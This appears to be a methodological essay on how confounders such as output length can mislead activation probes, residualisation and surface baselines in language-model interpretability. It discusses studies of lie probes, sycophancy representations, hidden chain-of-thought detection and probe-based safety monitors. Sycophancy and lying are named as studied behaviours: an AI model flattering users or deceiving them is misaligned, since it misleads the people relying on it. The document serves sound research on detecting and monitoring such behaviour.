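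This matters whenever the label also correlates with C². If 80% of the short and long answers are lies but only 20% of the medium ones are, the AUROC for lying is 0.78 both before and after residualisation, even though the activation encodes only length.

The researcher could instead give each length its own indicator, a variable that is 1 for answers of that length and 0 for the rest. The regression then subtracts the average for each length, and in this example nothing remains.

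Groups with equal averages can still be easy to tell apart. Suppose two coordinates are each +1 or −1 at random, but are always equal in long answers and always opposite in short ones. Each coordinate averages 0 in both groups, so residualisation subtracts nothing. But the product of the coordinates is 1 for every long answer and −1 for every short one. A linear probe cannot compute that product, but a small neural network can. Whether residualisation is enough therefore depends on the classifier used afterwards. The same limit applies to methods that erase a concept from activations only so that linear classifiers cannot detect it.

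### Two ways to control for layer

Studies of steering vectors illustrate the choice between subtracting a line and subtracting group averages. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its output. Steering works better at some layers than at others, and *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes a diagnostic to predict which. The diagnostic applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations and measures how often this gives the right next word. Across 26 layers of one model and five families of prompts (130 observations), the diagnostic and the effect of steering had a rank correlation of 0.777. Both increase with depth, so Billa controlled for the layer index as a single number, and a partial correlation of 0.507 remained (p < 10⁻⁹).

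However, neither quantity increases linearly with depth. The diagnostic is zero in layers 0 to 15 for all five families and climbs steeply from about layer 18, and steering at early layers has no effect. Two quantities that depend only on depth, one jumping from 0 to 1 at layer 18 and the other at layer 21, would have a partial correlation of 0.42 after controlling for the layer index. With 130 observations, that would be significant at p < 10⁻⁵. So depth alone could account for much of a partial correlation of 0.507.

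Billa also shuffled the steering effects among the layers within each family, and none of 10,000 shuffles matched the original correlation. But shuffling also destroys the trend with depth, so this test cannot show that the correlation exceeds what depth would produce. The pooled data include five families at each layer, so Billa could have added an indicator for every layer. This would not have been possible in the analyses of single families, which have only one observation per layer. Billa's other main result is less exposed to this problem because it compares concepts instead of layers. Across 24 controlled families of concepts, the diagnostic's peak value predicted the largest steering effect with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 on five models.

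*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) used an indicator for each layer to control for depth. The study covered six models and 38 data sets, with each combination of data set and layer as one observation. Its best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared distance between the average activations of two classes divided by the variance within the classes. Residualising both this ratio and steerability on the layer indicators reduced their correlation from 0.76 to 0.74. Because the indicators remove the average at every layer, no trend with depth, whatever its shape, can explain the remaining correlation.

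The intrinsic dimension of the activations, an estimate of how many independent directions they vary along, fared worse as a predictor. Its correlation with steerability was 0.16 to 0.39 in the six models, but with layer indicators included, the correlation across models was 0.07. Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that the original correlations reflected differences between layers.

They also controlled for the data set, but in a separate analysis. If both variables were just the sum of a layer effect and a data-set effect, controlling for either effect alone would leave a strong correlation, and only controlling for both together would remove it. Whether to remove the data-set effect depends on the question, since someone choosing between data sets for steering wants to know how they differ.

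### No test works for every continuous confounder

A researcher cannot use an indicator for every value of a continuous confounder, such as the average frequency of the words in an answer. Each value occurs only once, so the indicators would remove all the variation in the activations and leave nothing to analyse. She has to assume something about how the activations change from one value to the next.

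Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that a researcher cannot avoid this assumption by finding a better test. A test is valid at the 5% level if it reports a dependence in at most 5% of samples whenever activations and label are independent given the confounder. If a test is valid for every distribution with a continuous confounder, it also reports a dependence in at most 5% of samples when there really is one, whatever the sample size. Such a test is no better at detecting dependence than ignoring the data and reporting a dependence at random 5% of the time.

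Testing for independence given a confounder is difficult, roughly because no two cases share the same value of the confounder. Any test has to compare cases with nearly equal values, and some distributions change sharply even between the closest neighbours. Independence without a confounder is easier to test, because the researcher can shuffle the labels and see how often chance produces an association as strong as the one she found.

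The theorem rules out a test that needs no assumptions, but it leaves several options:

- If the confounder has only a few values, the researcher can test within each value and combine the results. Token counts are whole numbers, so the theorem does not strictly apply to length, although with few answers at each exact length she faces much the same problem.
- If she knows the distribution of the label given the confounder, the hypothesis becomes testable. An interpretability researcher can arrange this by deciding at random, with probabilities she has set for each length, which questions call for a lie.
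- If she is willing to assume that the relationships are smooth enough for a regression to learn, she can use a test designed for that assumption.

Shah and Peters' test, the generalised covariance measure, residualises both the score and the label on the confounder, using any regression method that suits the data, and checks whether the products of the two remainders average to zero. The test is valid if the average squared errors of the two regressions, multiplied together, shrink faster than 1/n as the sample size n grows, so neither regression has to be especially accurate on its own.

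The two regressions' errors multiply, which is another reason to residualise both the score and the label. Suppose each regression is typically off by 0.1. If there is no real link between score and label, the errors can leave a covariance of at most 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If the researcher residualises only the score, its error is multiplied instead by the standard deviation of the share of lies across lengths. In the toy data, that share is 90% among long answers and 10% among short ones, a standard deviation of 0.4, so the bound rises to 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04.

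The measure can also miss a link because it averages over all values of the confounder, so a link that is positive among short answers and negative among long ones can cancel out. A sensitive test for any dependence between the remainders can wrongly indicate a link, even if the regressions are perfect. Shah and Peters give an example in which two variables each average zero at every value of a third, but both spread more widely as the third moves away from zero. The two are independent given the third, and their remainders are uncorrelated. But the remainders are not independent, because when one is far from zero, the other tends to be too.

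### Information that leaks in through the regression

In decoding studies of brain scans, as in probing, good decoding does not reveal which source of information produced it. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) discuss this problem in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*. Neuroimaging researchers commonly residualise each measurement on the confounders before they train a classifier, and the result depends on how they fit that regression.

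Suppose a researcher has 50 long lies and 50 short truths, and the activations are pure noise in 100 dimensions. She residualises all 100 activations on length, then trains a difference-of-means probe on 25 lies and 25 truths and tests it on the rest. The AUROC is about 0.08, when it should be about 0.5.

The regression gives lies and truths the same average across the whole data set. If the two averages happen to differ in the training half, they must differ by the same amount in the opposite direction in the test half. The probe learns the direction from the training half, so it ranks the test half backwards. An AUROC of 0.08 is an obvious sign of a mistake, but when the link between length and lying is weaker, the bias is smaller and could cancel part of a real signal without being noticed.

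The remedy is to fit the regression on the training half only and apply the same coefficients to the test half. *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty Underlies the Distortion of Relative Frequency* applies this method, called cross-validated confound regression, to magnetic recordings of brain activity. The researchers fitted a separate regression for each sensor and each moment after the stimulus, using eight confounders, including average brightness, and then decoded from the residuals.

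That does not prevent every leak. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) warn in *Confound-leakage* that removing confounds can itself introduce leakage. For example, a feature of the activations may be exactly 0 for almost every answer. Such features are common in interpretability because researchers often use sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. Suppose the feature has nothing to do with length. By chance, the fitted slope b will still differ slightly from 0. Residualisation then turns each 0 into −a − bN, where N is now the token count, so the value is different for every length.

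A feature that contained no information about length now encodes it almost perfectly. A linear probe gains little from this, since the residuals are uncorrelated with length in the training data. But a decision tree can recover length from the feature's typical values and, if length predicts lying, use it to predict lying. Fitting the regression only on the training half does not prevent this, because the same coefficients encode the length of the test answers in the same way.

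### A regression fitted in one domain and used in another

The relation between a confounder and the activations can also differ from one kind of text to another. Gulati and Wunder prove a short lemma about this case. Let B_S be the coefficients in the source domain, where the researcher fits the regression, and B_T the coefficients that would be right in the target domain, where she applies it. If F_T are the target activations and X_T the target's surface features, the remainder is

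F_T − X_T·B_S = (F_T − X_T·B_T) + X_T·(B_T − B_S)

The first bracket is what correct residualisation would have left. The final term is an added error that depends only on the surface features and the change in the coefficients.

Suppose 100 extra tokens raise an activation by 1 in the source domain but by only 0.5 in the target domain. The regression fitted on the source domain subtracts 1 for every 100 tokens, so in the target domain the residual falls by 0.5 for every 100 tokens. The influence of length is as large as before, with the opposite sign. If length had no influence in the target domain, residualisation would introduce one. With a single feature, residualisation reduces the influence of length as long as the source coefficient has the same sign as the target coefficient and is less than twice as large.

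Gulati and Wunder trained probes on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested them on the harder MATH set. The table gives the AUROC on MATH. The figures for the residualised probe trained on MATH are its score after transfer plus the reported drop.

| Model | Raw, trained on MATH | Residualised, trained on MATH | Raw, trained on GSM8K | Residualised, trained on GSM8K | Surface features only, trained on GSM8K |
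|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.914 | 0.902 | 0.808 | 0.567 | 0.801 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.888 | 0.873 | 0.763 | 0.624 | 0.772 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.865 | 0.853 | 0.595 | 0.448 | 0.771 |

Within MATH, residualisation lowers the probe's score by less than 0.02, which suggests that the probe depends little on anything the seven features predict linearly. After the transfer, the residualised probe does far worse than the raw one, and for Llama it ranks answers slightly worse than chance. Testing the control only within one data set would not have revealed this problem.

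This pattern fits the lemma, but Gulati and Wunder conclude only that residualisation *may* make the shift worse. The model's numerical precision and maximum reply length also differed between the two data sets. In the other direction, from MATH to GSM8K, residualisation lowered the transferred AUROC by only 0.006 to 0.045. Gulati and Wunder suggest refitting the regression on the target domain as a more direct test. This would need activations and surface features from the new domain but no correctness labels, so it would be fairly easy to do.

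### The length of a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they usually write more when a problem is harder. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, ask whether harder problems also change the path the activations follow as the model writes. They record the activation at every tenth token and measure the path's directness, which is the straight-line distance from the first activation to the last divided by the total distance travelled.

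Longer paths are less direct for geometric reasons. A path of n equal steps in random directions typically ends about √n step lengths from where it began, so its directness is about 1/√n, or 0.1 for 100 steps and 0.05 for 400. Directness would therefore fall on hard problems even if the model just did the same thing for longer.

The researchers compared six reasoning models with matched models without reasoning training, on 500 problems in each of three domains. They estimated each problem's difficulty from the successes and failures of 32 models. Then they fitted a straight line to directness against the logarithm of length, separately for each model and layer, and correlated the residuals with difficulty.

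| Domain | Reasoning models, adjusted | Matched models, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Logic puzzles | +0.26 | +0.24 |

For reasoning models on programming problems, the median correlation was −0.73 before adjustment and positive after it. Gjølbye and colleagues conclude that harder programming problems tend to have more direct paths after accounting for length, and that reasoning training is associated with this pattern.

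They repeated the analysis with a fit on 1/√length, with logarithms of both length and directness, and with matching within bins of length. Across models, the directness results from the main method correlated at 0.96 with those from the 1/√length fit, at about 0 with those from the double logarithm, and at −0.62 with those from the bins. The gap between reasoning models and matched models on programming appeared under all four methods, though its size varied. This is good evidence that the two groups of models differ, but the strength of the effect in any one model depends on an arbitrary choice of adjustment.

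They also measured how much the sharpness of the path's bends varies, and they consider this measure more stable across the four methods. For the reasoning models on programming problems, its median correlations with difficulty were −0.50, −0.46, −0.25 and −0.02, so the association almost disappeared with at least one reasonable adjustment. The main adjustment also left a moderate correlation between this measure and length.

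### When length is a mediator

Even if the curve were exactly right, the adjusted correlation might not be the one to report. Harder problems lead models to write more, so length is a mediator between difficulty and the path. The correlation of −0.73 correctly describes how directness changes with difficulty when length is free to change too. The adjusted correlation describes this relationship among problems on which the model wrote the same amount, so it excludes any effect difficulty has by making the model write more.

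Comparing generations of equal length can also create an association, if something else affects both length and directness. Suppose a model sometimes wanders into dead ends for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Let difficulty D and wandering W be independent, with variance 1, and let

length = 2D + W
directness = −length − W

on suitable scales. Difficulty affects directness only by way of length. The raw correlation between difficulty and directness is −0.71. After residualising directness on length, it is +0.45.

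The sign reverses because controlling for length means comparing hard and easy problems whose generations are equally long. If both generations are of average length, the model wandered unusually little on the hard problem and a lot on the easy one. Hard problems then look more direct, even though difficulty has no effect of its own on the path. These figures are close to those for the reasoning models on programming problems, so a reversal of this size is not enough to establish a separate effect of difficulty, though the similarity does not show that wandering explains the study's result. Gjølbye and colleagues averaged five runs per problem, which reduces chance wandering but not wandering that a particular problem regularly causes. They describe their finding as an association, not a causal mechanism.

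Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, had the same problem with a different measure. They ask whether a model given a plain question behaves more like it does when told to reason step by step or when told to give only the answer. Their score combines six features, including the model's uncertainty about each next token and the effect of suppressing some of its activations. A positive score means the behaviour is closer to step-by-step reasoning. Most of the features correlate with output length, so they residualised all six on the logarithm of that length.

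As a check, they computed the score on tasks that need no chain of reasoning, such as one-step sums and well-known facts. The score was significantly positive in five of eight tests without the adjustment, but significant in only one with it, and that result was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. On GSM8K, where the problems need several steps, the adjusted score remained clearly positive for both models. This is good evidence that the adjustment removed an artefact of length.

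The control tasks contain no hidden reasoning, so they cannot show whether adjusting for length also removed something real. Singh and colleagues object that if a plain question causes hidden reasoning, and that reasoning causes a longer output, the adjustment discards real signal along with the artefact.

The comparison has another weakness on one set of yes-or-no questions. The answer-only outputs were always five or six tokens long, while nearly all the others had more than a hundred, so the regression line crosses a range with almost no data. The adjusted score depends on the relationship between length and score being linear across that range.

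Singh and colleagues conclude that researchers would have to intervene on length directly to find out whether it is a confounder or a mediator here. For measures of the path, a researcher could compare only the first 500 tokens of every generation. All the paths would then have the same number of steps without any regression, however much the model wrote afterwards. This would still exclude generations shorter than 500 tokens, which are mostly those on easy problems.

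## What does it show when a probe beats a surface baseline?

Residualisation changes the activations and tests what can still be decoded from them. Researchers can instead test how well the label can be predicted without the activations, using a surface baseline, which is a classifier that uses only simple features of the text, such as its length or word counts. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the model represents anything beyond those features.

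In the first lie-probe example, a baseline that uses only length has an AUROC of 0.90. The probe has the same AUROC if the activations encode length but not lying. If they encode both, its AUROC is 1. The comparison gives the right answer in both cases because the baseline measures length exactly.

When question difficulty is the confounder, a probe can beat the baseline without any information about lying. In one such case, a baseline that uses a judge's difficulty ratings, which are right 90% of the time, has an AUROC of 0.82, while the probe has an AUROC of 0.90. The probe scores higher only because the activations are a better measure of difficulty than the ratings.

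Several comparisons go under the name of baseline or control, and each tests a different rival explanation:

| Comparison | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on a random label for each word | The probe has memorised which label goes with which word |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | The score is luck, or information leaks from the test data into training |
| Classifier on word counts or n-grams (runs of n words or characters) | The wording gives the label away |
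| Probe on the embedding layer | The information enters with the words, before the network computes anything |
| Classifier on the model's own answer or confidence | The activations add nothing to what the model's output already reveals |

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained probes to tell whether a German text came from a person or an AI. He compared them with classifiers on character n-grams, word n-grams and 14 surface statistics, and with a probe on the average input embedding. He also repeated the procedure with shuffled labels. Both the probes and the word n-grams separated the two classes well, so the probes alone are weak evidence that the models compute anything special about authorship. Laubrock's main claim is that the models failed to use available information. When he asked them directly who had written a text, their answers separated the classes poorly and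 often ranked them the wrong way round. He therefore needed the probes only to establish that the information was available.

### Random labels and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examines what a probe can learn by itself. Its main example is part-of-speech tagging, which assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 grammatical tags. A probe could do this from the word's identity alone, by looking up the tag it saw in training.

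For their control task, Hewitt and Liang assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag every time the word occurred, whatever the context. The tags have no grammatical meaning, so a probe can only succeed by memorising the tag for each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table gives results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

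| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes do equally well on the real task. But the large network can also learn an arbitrary tag for almost every word, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence that ELMo organises words by grammar. Low selectivity shows only that the probe could have memorised the real tags. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help.

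Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than one on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may arise because a probe can identify the word more easily from that layer.

Shuffling labels instead tests for faults in the procedure. If every occurrence of a word gets its own random label, the probe has nothing to memorise that would help on new data, so it should score at chance there. A better score would point to a fault.

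Neither test protects against a confounder. In the version of the toy example where the activations carry only length, a probe trained on random labels scores about 0.50 on new answers, because those labels are unrelated to length. The probe trained on the lie labels scores 0.90. From this gap of 0.40 alone, a researcher would correctly conclude that the probe had found something real in the activations, but it would have found only length.

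### A narrow margin and a wide one

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, wrote conversations in which a user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant disagrees, and the user pushes back with a phrase like "That's not correct." The two models studied, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, then wrote the assistant's next reply. Another model labelled each conversation as sycophantic or not, and the researchers kept 500 of each kind per model and topic type, making sure both kinds had the same average length.

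They trained linear probes on the activations at the end of the conversation. As a baseline, they trained a logistic regression on the reply's TF-IDF features, which are word counts weighted toward rarer words.

| Model | Kind of claim | Probe AUROC | Word-count AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Factual | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Gemma | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Llama | Factual | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Llama | Opinion | 0.92 | 0.84 |

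Baez and colleagues report a margin of 0.01–0.03 on Gemma and 0.03–0.08 on Llama. They acknowledge that the Gemma probe may rely partly on surface features, but conclude that the activations, particularly in Llama, must contain at least some structure that is "not recoverable from text alone". That conclusion is too strong. A model computes its activations from the text, so a good enough text classifier could recover whatever they contain. The margin shows only that the activations contain some structure this word-count classifier missed.

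Even the smaller conclusion has a problem, because the baseline saw only the reply, while the activations at the end of a conversation can also reflect the claim, the first answer and the pushback. If a model gives in to pushback more often on some topics than on others, a probe can use the topic to predict when it will, which the baseline mostly cannot do. A fairer baseline would have used the whole conversation. The smallest margins could also be due to chance. Each test set had about 100 conversations, and on a single set of that size an AUROC near 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.03. Averaging over five random splits reduces this error, but hardly enough to make a gap of 0.01 meaningful.

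The baseline would have been most useful for the study's main comparison. On Gemma, a probe trained on factual sycophancy still reached 0.91 on opinions, and the opposite transfer reached 0.87. On Llama, the figures were 0.61 and 0.70. Baez and colleagues conclude that Gemma represents the two kinds of sycophancy in much the same way and Llama represents them more separately. But Gemma may simply use the same phrases for both. In the published examples, its replies to a factual and to an opinionated user both begin "Okay, I understand you disagree." The researchers could have trained the word-count classifier on one kind and tested it on the other. If it transferred as well as the probe on Gemma and as badly on Llama, the phrasing would explain the difference between the models. (They also tested steering vectors, which is separate evidence.)

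In Sandoval and Topcu's *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a probe clearly outperforms a surface baseline. They studied safety classifiers, which label a prompt and its response as safe or unsafe. The probe used the classifier's internal state to estimate whether its verdict was wrong under a written safety policy, and the system reversed verdicts that were probably wrong. The baseline used word and character n-grams from the same prompt and response, with the same labels, data splits and reversal threshold.

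Across three classifiers and two data sets, the probe caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifier had passed. The n-gram baseline caught between 7% and 56%, and trailed the probe by at least 21.6 percentage points in every combination of classifier and data set. Here the baseline had access to everything the classifier had access to, so missing context cannot explain the gap.

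Sandoval and Topcu also used the classifier's own confidence as a baseline. It came within 5.1 points of the probe on the share of all verdicts that agreed with the policy, but trailed by 10 to 48 points on the share of unsafe items caught, so the size of the probe's advantage depends heavily on the measure. The n-gram comparison also fixes the threshold for reversing a verdict, not the false-alarm rate, so the gap may be larger or smaller than it would be at equal false-alarm rates.

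Sandoval and Topcu ran the n-gram comparison in response to *False Sense of Security* (2026), which, by their account, found that n-grams do about as well as probes at detecting malicious prompts. The two findings are compatible, because malicious prompts may often contain telltale words, whereas Sandoval and Topcu try to predict the mistakes of a classifier that has already used such words.

Even this clear win does not show that the classifier represents its own verdict as wrong. The probe uses a large language model's processing of the text, while n-grams ignore most of the meaning. A separate language model given the same text might predict the errors just as well. That possibility doesn't matter if the goal is to correct verdicts with little extra compute, but it does matter for a claim about what the classifier represents.

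### What the activations add

A probe and a baseline with equal scores may use different information. Suppose each correctly labels 80% of lies and 80% of truths, and their mistakes are independent. Each has an AUROC of 0.80, so the probe does not beat the baseline, but adding their labels for each statement gives an AUROC of 0.90. If they always made the same mistakes, the combination would stay at 0.80.

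*Conditional probing* (2021), by Hewitt and colleagues, turns this into a method. With baseline features B and activations A, the quantity of interest is

gain = performance of a classifier on (B, A) − performance of a classifier on B alone

For parts of speech, B could be the word's identity, and the gain would then measure how much the activations reveal about the tag beyond the word itself. The study of looped models described earlier made this kind of comparison. A positive gain has the same weakness as a win over the baseline. In the difficulty example, adding the activations to the judge's ratings raises the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.90, even though the activations contain nothing about lying.

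Instead of predicting labels from activations, *Beyond Decodability* predicts activations from labels and other features. The researchers call this an encoding probe. They fit a linear regression (ridge regression, which penalises large weights) from all the features to the activations and measure the unexplained variance:

UV = residual sum of squares / total sum of squares = 1 − R²

Then they drop one group of features, refit the regression, and measure how much UV rises on test data. The rise is what that group contributes beyond the other features.

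In the toy example, lying and length together predict the activations exactly, so UV is 0. If the activations have a direction for lying, dropping the lie label raises UV to 18%, because length predicts only 64% of the variance in lying. Otherwise, UV stays at 0.

The encoding probe can rank features very differently from an ordinary probe. In the speech model wav2vec2, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. But dropping speech-sound features from the encoding probe raised UV more than dropping speaker identity did. In the top layers of a version tuned to identify speakers, speech sounds were still decodable but hardly helped predict the activations.

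The researchers also tested whether syntax contributes anything once the words are known. Dropping the syntactic features raised UV in both text and speech models, even with the lexical features still in the regression. They conclude that lexical correlations cannot fully explain why syntax can be decoded. But the result depends on how well the lexical features capture the words, and the researchers describe these features, a fixed vector for each word, as a proxy. The syntactic features also include word position and sentence length, which models can represent without representing any grammar, so part of the rise in UV may come from these. Dropping only the grammatical tags and tree depths would be a better test.

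An encoding probe also weights each direction in proportion to its variance, which can hide a property that is easy to decode. Baez and colleagues found that in Gemma's last layer, the direction that best separates sycophantic replies from the rest carries only 0.1% of the variance.

### Why subtracting the baseline's score can fail

Benchmark contamination means that a model has seen a benchmark's questions in training, so its score partly measures memory. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), a single-author preprint, examines whether a probe can detect contamination. The probe is trained to separate a suspect set of questions from a reference set the model has not seen. If it succeeds, the model may represent familiar questions differently, or the two sets may just differ as texts.

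Braun reports evidence of this danger. An earlier probe reached an AUROC of 0.698 on WikiMIA, where the texts from the training period are older than the unseen ones. It reached only 0.540 and 0.519 on models whose developers had deliberately added benchmark questions to the training data, where the seen and unseen questions did not differ in date.

Braun takes the activations from the question alone, before the answer. Contamination makes correct answers more likely, so a probe that had access to the answer could pick up the model's improved performance and mistake it for independent evidence of memory. He compares the probe with a baseline on four groups of features, which he calls the nuisance family:

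- the average input embedding of the question
- character n-grams of three to five characters
- six surface statistics, including length and the share of digits
- measures of how predictable the text is to another language model that has not trained on it

The last group is a demanding control, since contamination detectors often use such measures on the suspect model itself.

The natural statistic is the excess, which is the probe's balanced accuracy minus the baseline's. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on the two sets, so guessing gives 0.5. Braun simulated activations with 96 dimensions, 200 suspect questions and no contamination, then varied the number of dimensions in the control set. He tested the largest excess at any layer, using a threshold that should give a 5% false positive rate.

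| Dimensions in the control set | Baseline accuracy | False positives with the excess | False positives with a contrast across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.652 | 3% | 2% |
| 400 | 0.609 | 53% | 0% |
| 1,200 | 0.570 | 99% | 2.5% |

The surface difference between the sets was the same throughout. With more dimensions and the same number of questions, the baseline estimates the useful direction less accurately, so its score falls and the probe appears to outperform it. The recommended nuisance family, n-gram features, usually has thousands of dimensions, which would put it at the bottom of the table or beyond.

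This result also affects ordinary comparisons between probes and text classifiers. Baez and colleagues, for instance, trained each classifier on about 800 conversations, and a word-count classifier can easily have more than 800 features. Its AUROC may therefore understate how well the wording predicts the label. Researchers should tune the baseline as carefully as the probe and check whether the baseline's score is still rising with more data.

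Braun's remedy is to test how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. He gives each layer ℓ a weight w_ℓ, with higher weights for later layers and a total of zero:

Σ w_ℓ (probe accuracy at ℓ − baseline accuracy) = Σ w_ℓ (probe accuracy at ℓ)

The baseline's accuracy is the same for every layer, so it cancels out of the contrast. For example, with weights of −1, 0 and 1 and probe accuracies of 0.65, 0.66 and 0.68, the contrast is 0.03 whatever the baseline's accuracy is. The last column of the table shows that this solves the problem of the control set's size. But it also removes the nuisance family from the test, and the baseline is now used only to check how different the two sets are as texts.

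### A placebo for the effect of depth

The contrast assumes that, without contamination, the probe's accuracy would be the same at every layer. But a network could make surface differences easier or harder to decode as it processes the text. In one of Braun's simulations, where surface separability grew by half with depth, the contrast gave a false positive 72% of the time. In another, accuracy fell from 0.754 at the embedding layer to 0.657 at the last layer, and the contrast could no longer detect contamination.

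To estimate the effect of depth, Braun uses a placebo. He splits some of the reference questions, none of which the model has seen, into two groups that differ on a surface feature. He searches for a split that a probe on the embedding layer can separate about as well as it separates the suspect and reference sets. Then he trains probes on the two placebo groups at every layer and subtracts their accuracies:

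T_adj = Σ w_ℓ (probe accuracy at ℓ − placebo accuracy at ℓ)

The placebo groups must be as large as the sets in the main comparison, because accuracy depends on sample size. In the earlier simulation, the corrected test lowered the false positive rate from 72% to 5%.

To find out how large T_adj could be by chance, Braun shuffles the labels many times, refitting the probe and recalculating the statistic each time. The resulting values form the null distribution. However, this procedure treats the placebo correction as fixed, even though a different random split of the reference questions would have given a different correction.

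When Braun repeated the split on real models with eight random seeds, the correction's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution. The problem did not appear in the simulations because their surface feature closely tracked the real difference between the questions. On real text, the feature is only a proxy for that difference, and a poor proxy makes the split nearly arbitrary.

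### Braun's audits of real models

Braun first audited two small models, Pythia 160M and 410M, whose training data are public. He compared training and validation texts from that data, separately for GitHub and Wikipedia. The nuisance baseline scored between 0.490 and 0.521, so the sets were hard to tell apart as texts. Braun found nothing in any of the four audits, with p-values of 0.94 or higher. On WikiMIA, the baseline scored 0.86 without using the model's later layers. The adjusted statistic was positive for both models, but Braun draws no conclusion about contamination because the difference between older and newer texts could explain this result.

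These six audits confirm that the placebo's accuracy varies with depth. It varied across layers by about 3 to 4 points in the GitHub and Wikipedia audits, and by 12.6 and 29.1 points in the two WikiMIA audits. Braun reports a correlation of 0.87 between this variation and the baseline's accuracy, and concludes that the correction is largest where the texts differ most. That correlation comes almost entirely from the contrast between WikiMIA and the other sets. Among the other four audits, the variation falls slightly as the baseline's accuracy rises, but the differences are tiny.

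A stronger test used models of 1.4 billion parameters whose developers had put a random subset of the questions from PIQA, a benchmark on everyday physical reasoning, into the training data. Since chance decided which questions went in, the seen and unseen questions should not differ systematically as texts, and the baseline scored only 0.508 to 0.515. Braun ran four audits:

| Copies of each question in training | Text given to the model | T_adj | p, correction treated as fixed | p, correction's variance included |
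|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Full record | +0.0035 | 0.210 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | +0.0049 | 0.080 | 0.221 |
| 7 | Full record | +0.0108 | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | −0.0046 | 0.909 | 0.803 |

Braun accounts for the correction's variance by adding random noise of the measured size to the null distribution. In the third audit, the correction's standard deviation was 1.31 times the null's, so the combined standard deviation is √(1 + 1.31²) ≈ 1.65 times the null's. If the null is bell-shaped, p = 0.0075 corresponds to a result about 2.43 standard deviations above the mean. Dividing 2.43 by 1.65 gives 1.47, or p ≈ 0.07, close to Braun's 0.0745.

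The apparent detection was doubtful even before this adjustment. It occurred in the model with 7 copies of each question but not in the one with 50. For the same questions, the sign reversed when the model read less of the record. The contrast was also not significant without the placebo correction. Braun therefore does not conclude that there was contamination.

The adjustment is approximate because it assumes that errors in the correction are independent of errors in the main comparison, although both use some of the same reference questions. It also makes the test less sensitive. In the simulations, the test found an effect 80% of the time when the probe's accuracy rose by one to two points between the embedding layer and its peak. With a null distribution 1.6 to 1.9 times as wide, the test would need a considerably larger rise to reach the same detection rate. The lack of detections is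 therefore weak evidence that no trace of the memorised questions exists.

### When the probe does no better

A linear probe can also miss a property that another simple probe would find. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, compared linear probes with quadratic ones, which can multiply activation values together. On a task about agreement between tokens, the quadratic probes' AUROC was 16.8 to 20.0 points higher across several sizes of Pythia. If a surface baseline had matched the linear probe there, a researcher could easily have concluded that the activations added nothing.

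A probe may also tie with a baseline only because the baseline is strong. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) compares probes on a 70-billion-parameter model with other language models that read each conversation and judged whether it was high-stakes. The probes did about as well as medium-sized models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, and the largest models generally did better. This is not evidence that the probed model fails to represent the stakes, since the other models may well represent them too. The result does support the paper's practical claim that probes can monitor conversations with about a millionth of the compute.

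McKenzie and colleagues also used a weak baseline, a word-count classifier, to filter their synthetic conversations before training. They removed conversations in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" largely revealed the label. This filtering makes it harder for a probe to succeed by recognising those words, but it doesn't remove cues that word counts miss.

A tie with a weak baseline is also ambiguous. If sycophantic replies always contained "you're right", word counts would identify them perfectly, and a probe could score no higher even if the model had a rich representation of sycophancy. To test for that representation, a researcher would need sycophantic and honest replies that word counts cannot tell apart.

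## Can inputs be built so that the confound does not vary?

Naturally occurring sycophantic and honest replies can usually be told apart by word counts, so researchers have to write or select replies that cannot. They aim for exchangeable sets, meaning two sets of inputs that nobody could tell apart better than chance if the target property were absent. With such sets, researchers do not have to list the confounders, measure them or guess the form of their influence. Braun requires exchangeability for his contamination test because later statistics cannot repair a badly chosen reference set.

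### What each design guarantees

Braun ranks the designs in the first three rows below in this order. Matching after the fact guarantees the least.

| Design | Why the sets should be alike | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Chance alone decides which item goes where | Chance imbalances, which shrink as the sets grow |
| Commissioned twin | Writers match a new set to the old one on listed features | Any feature missing from the list |
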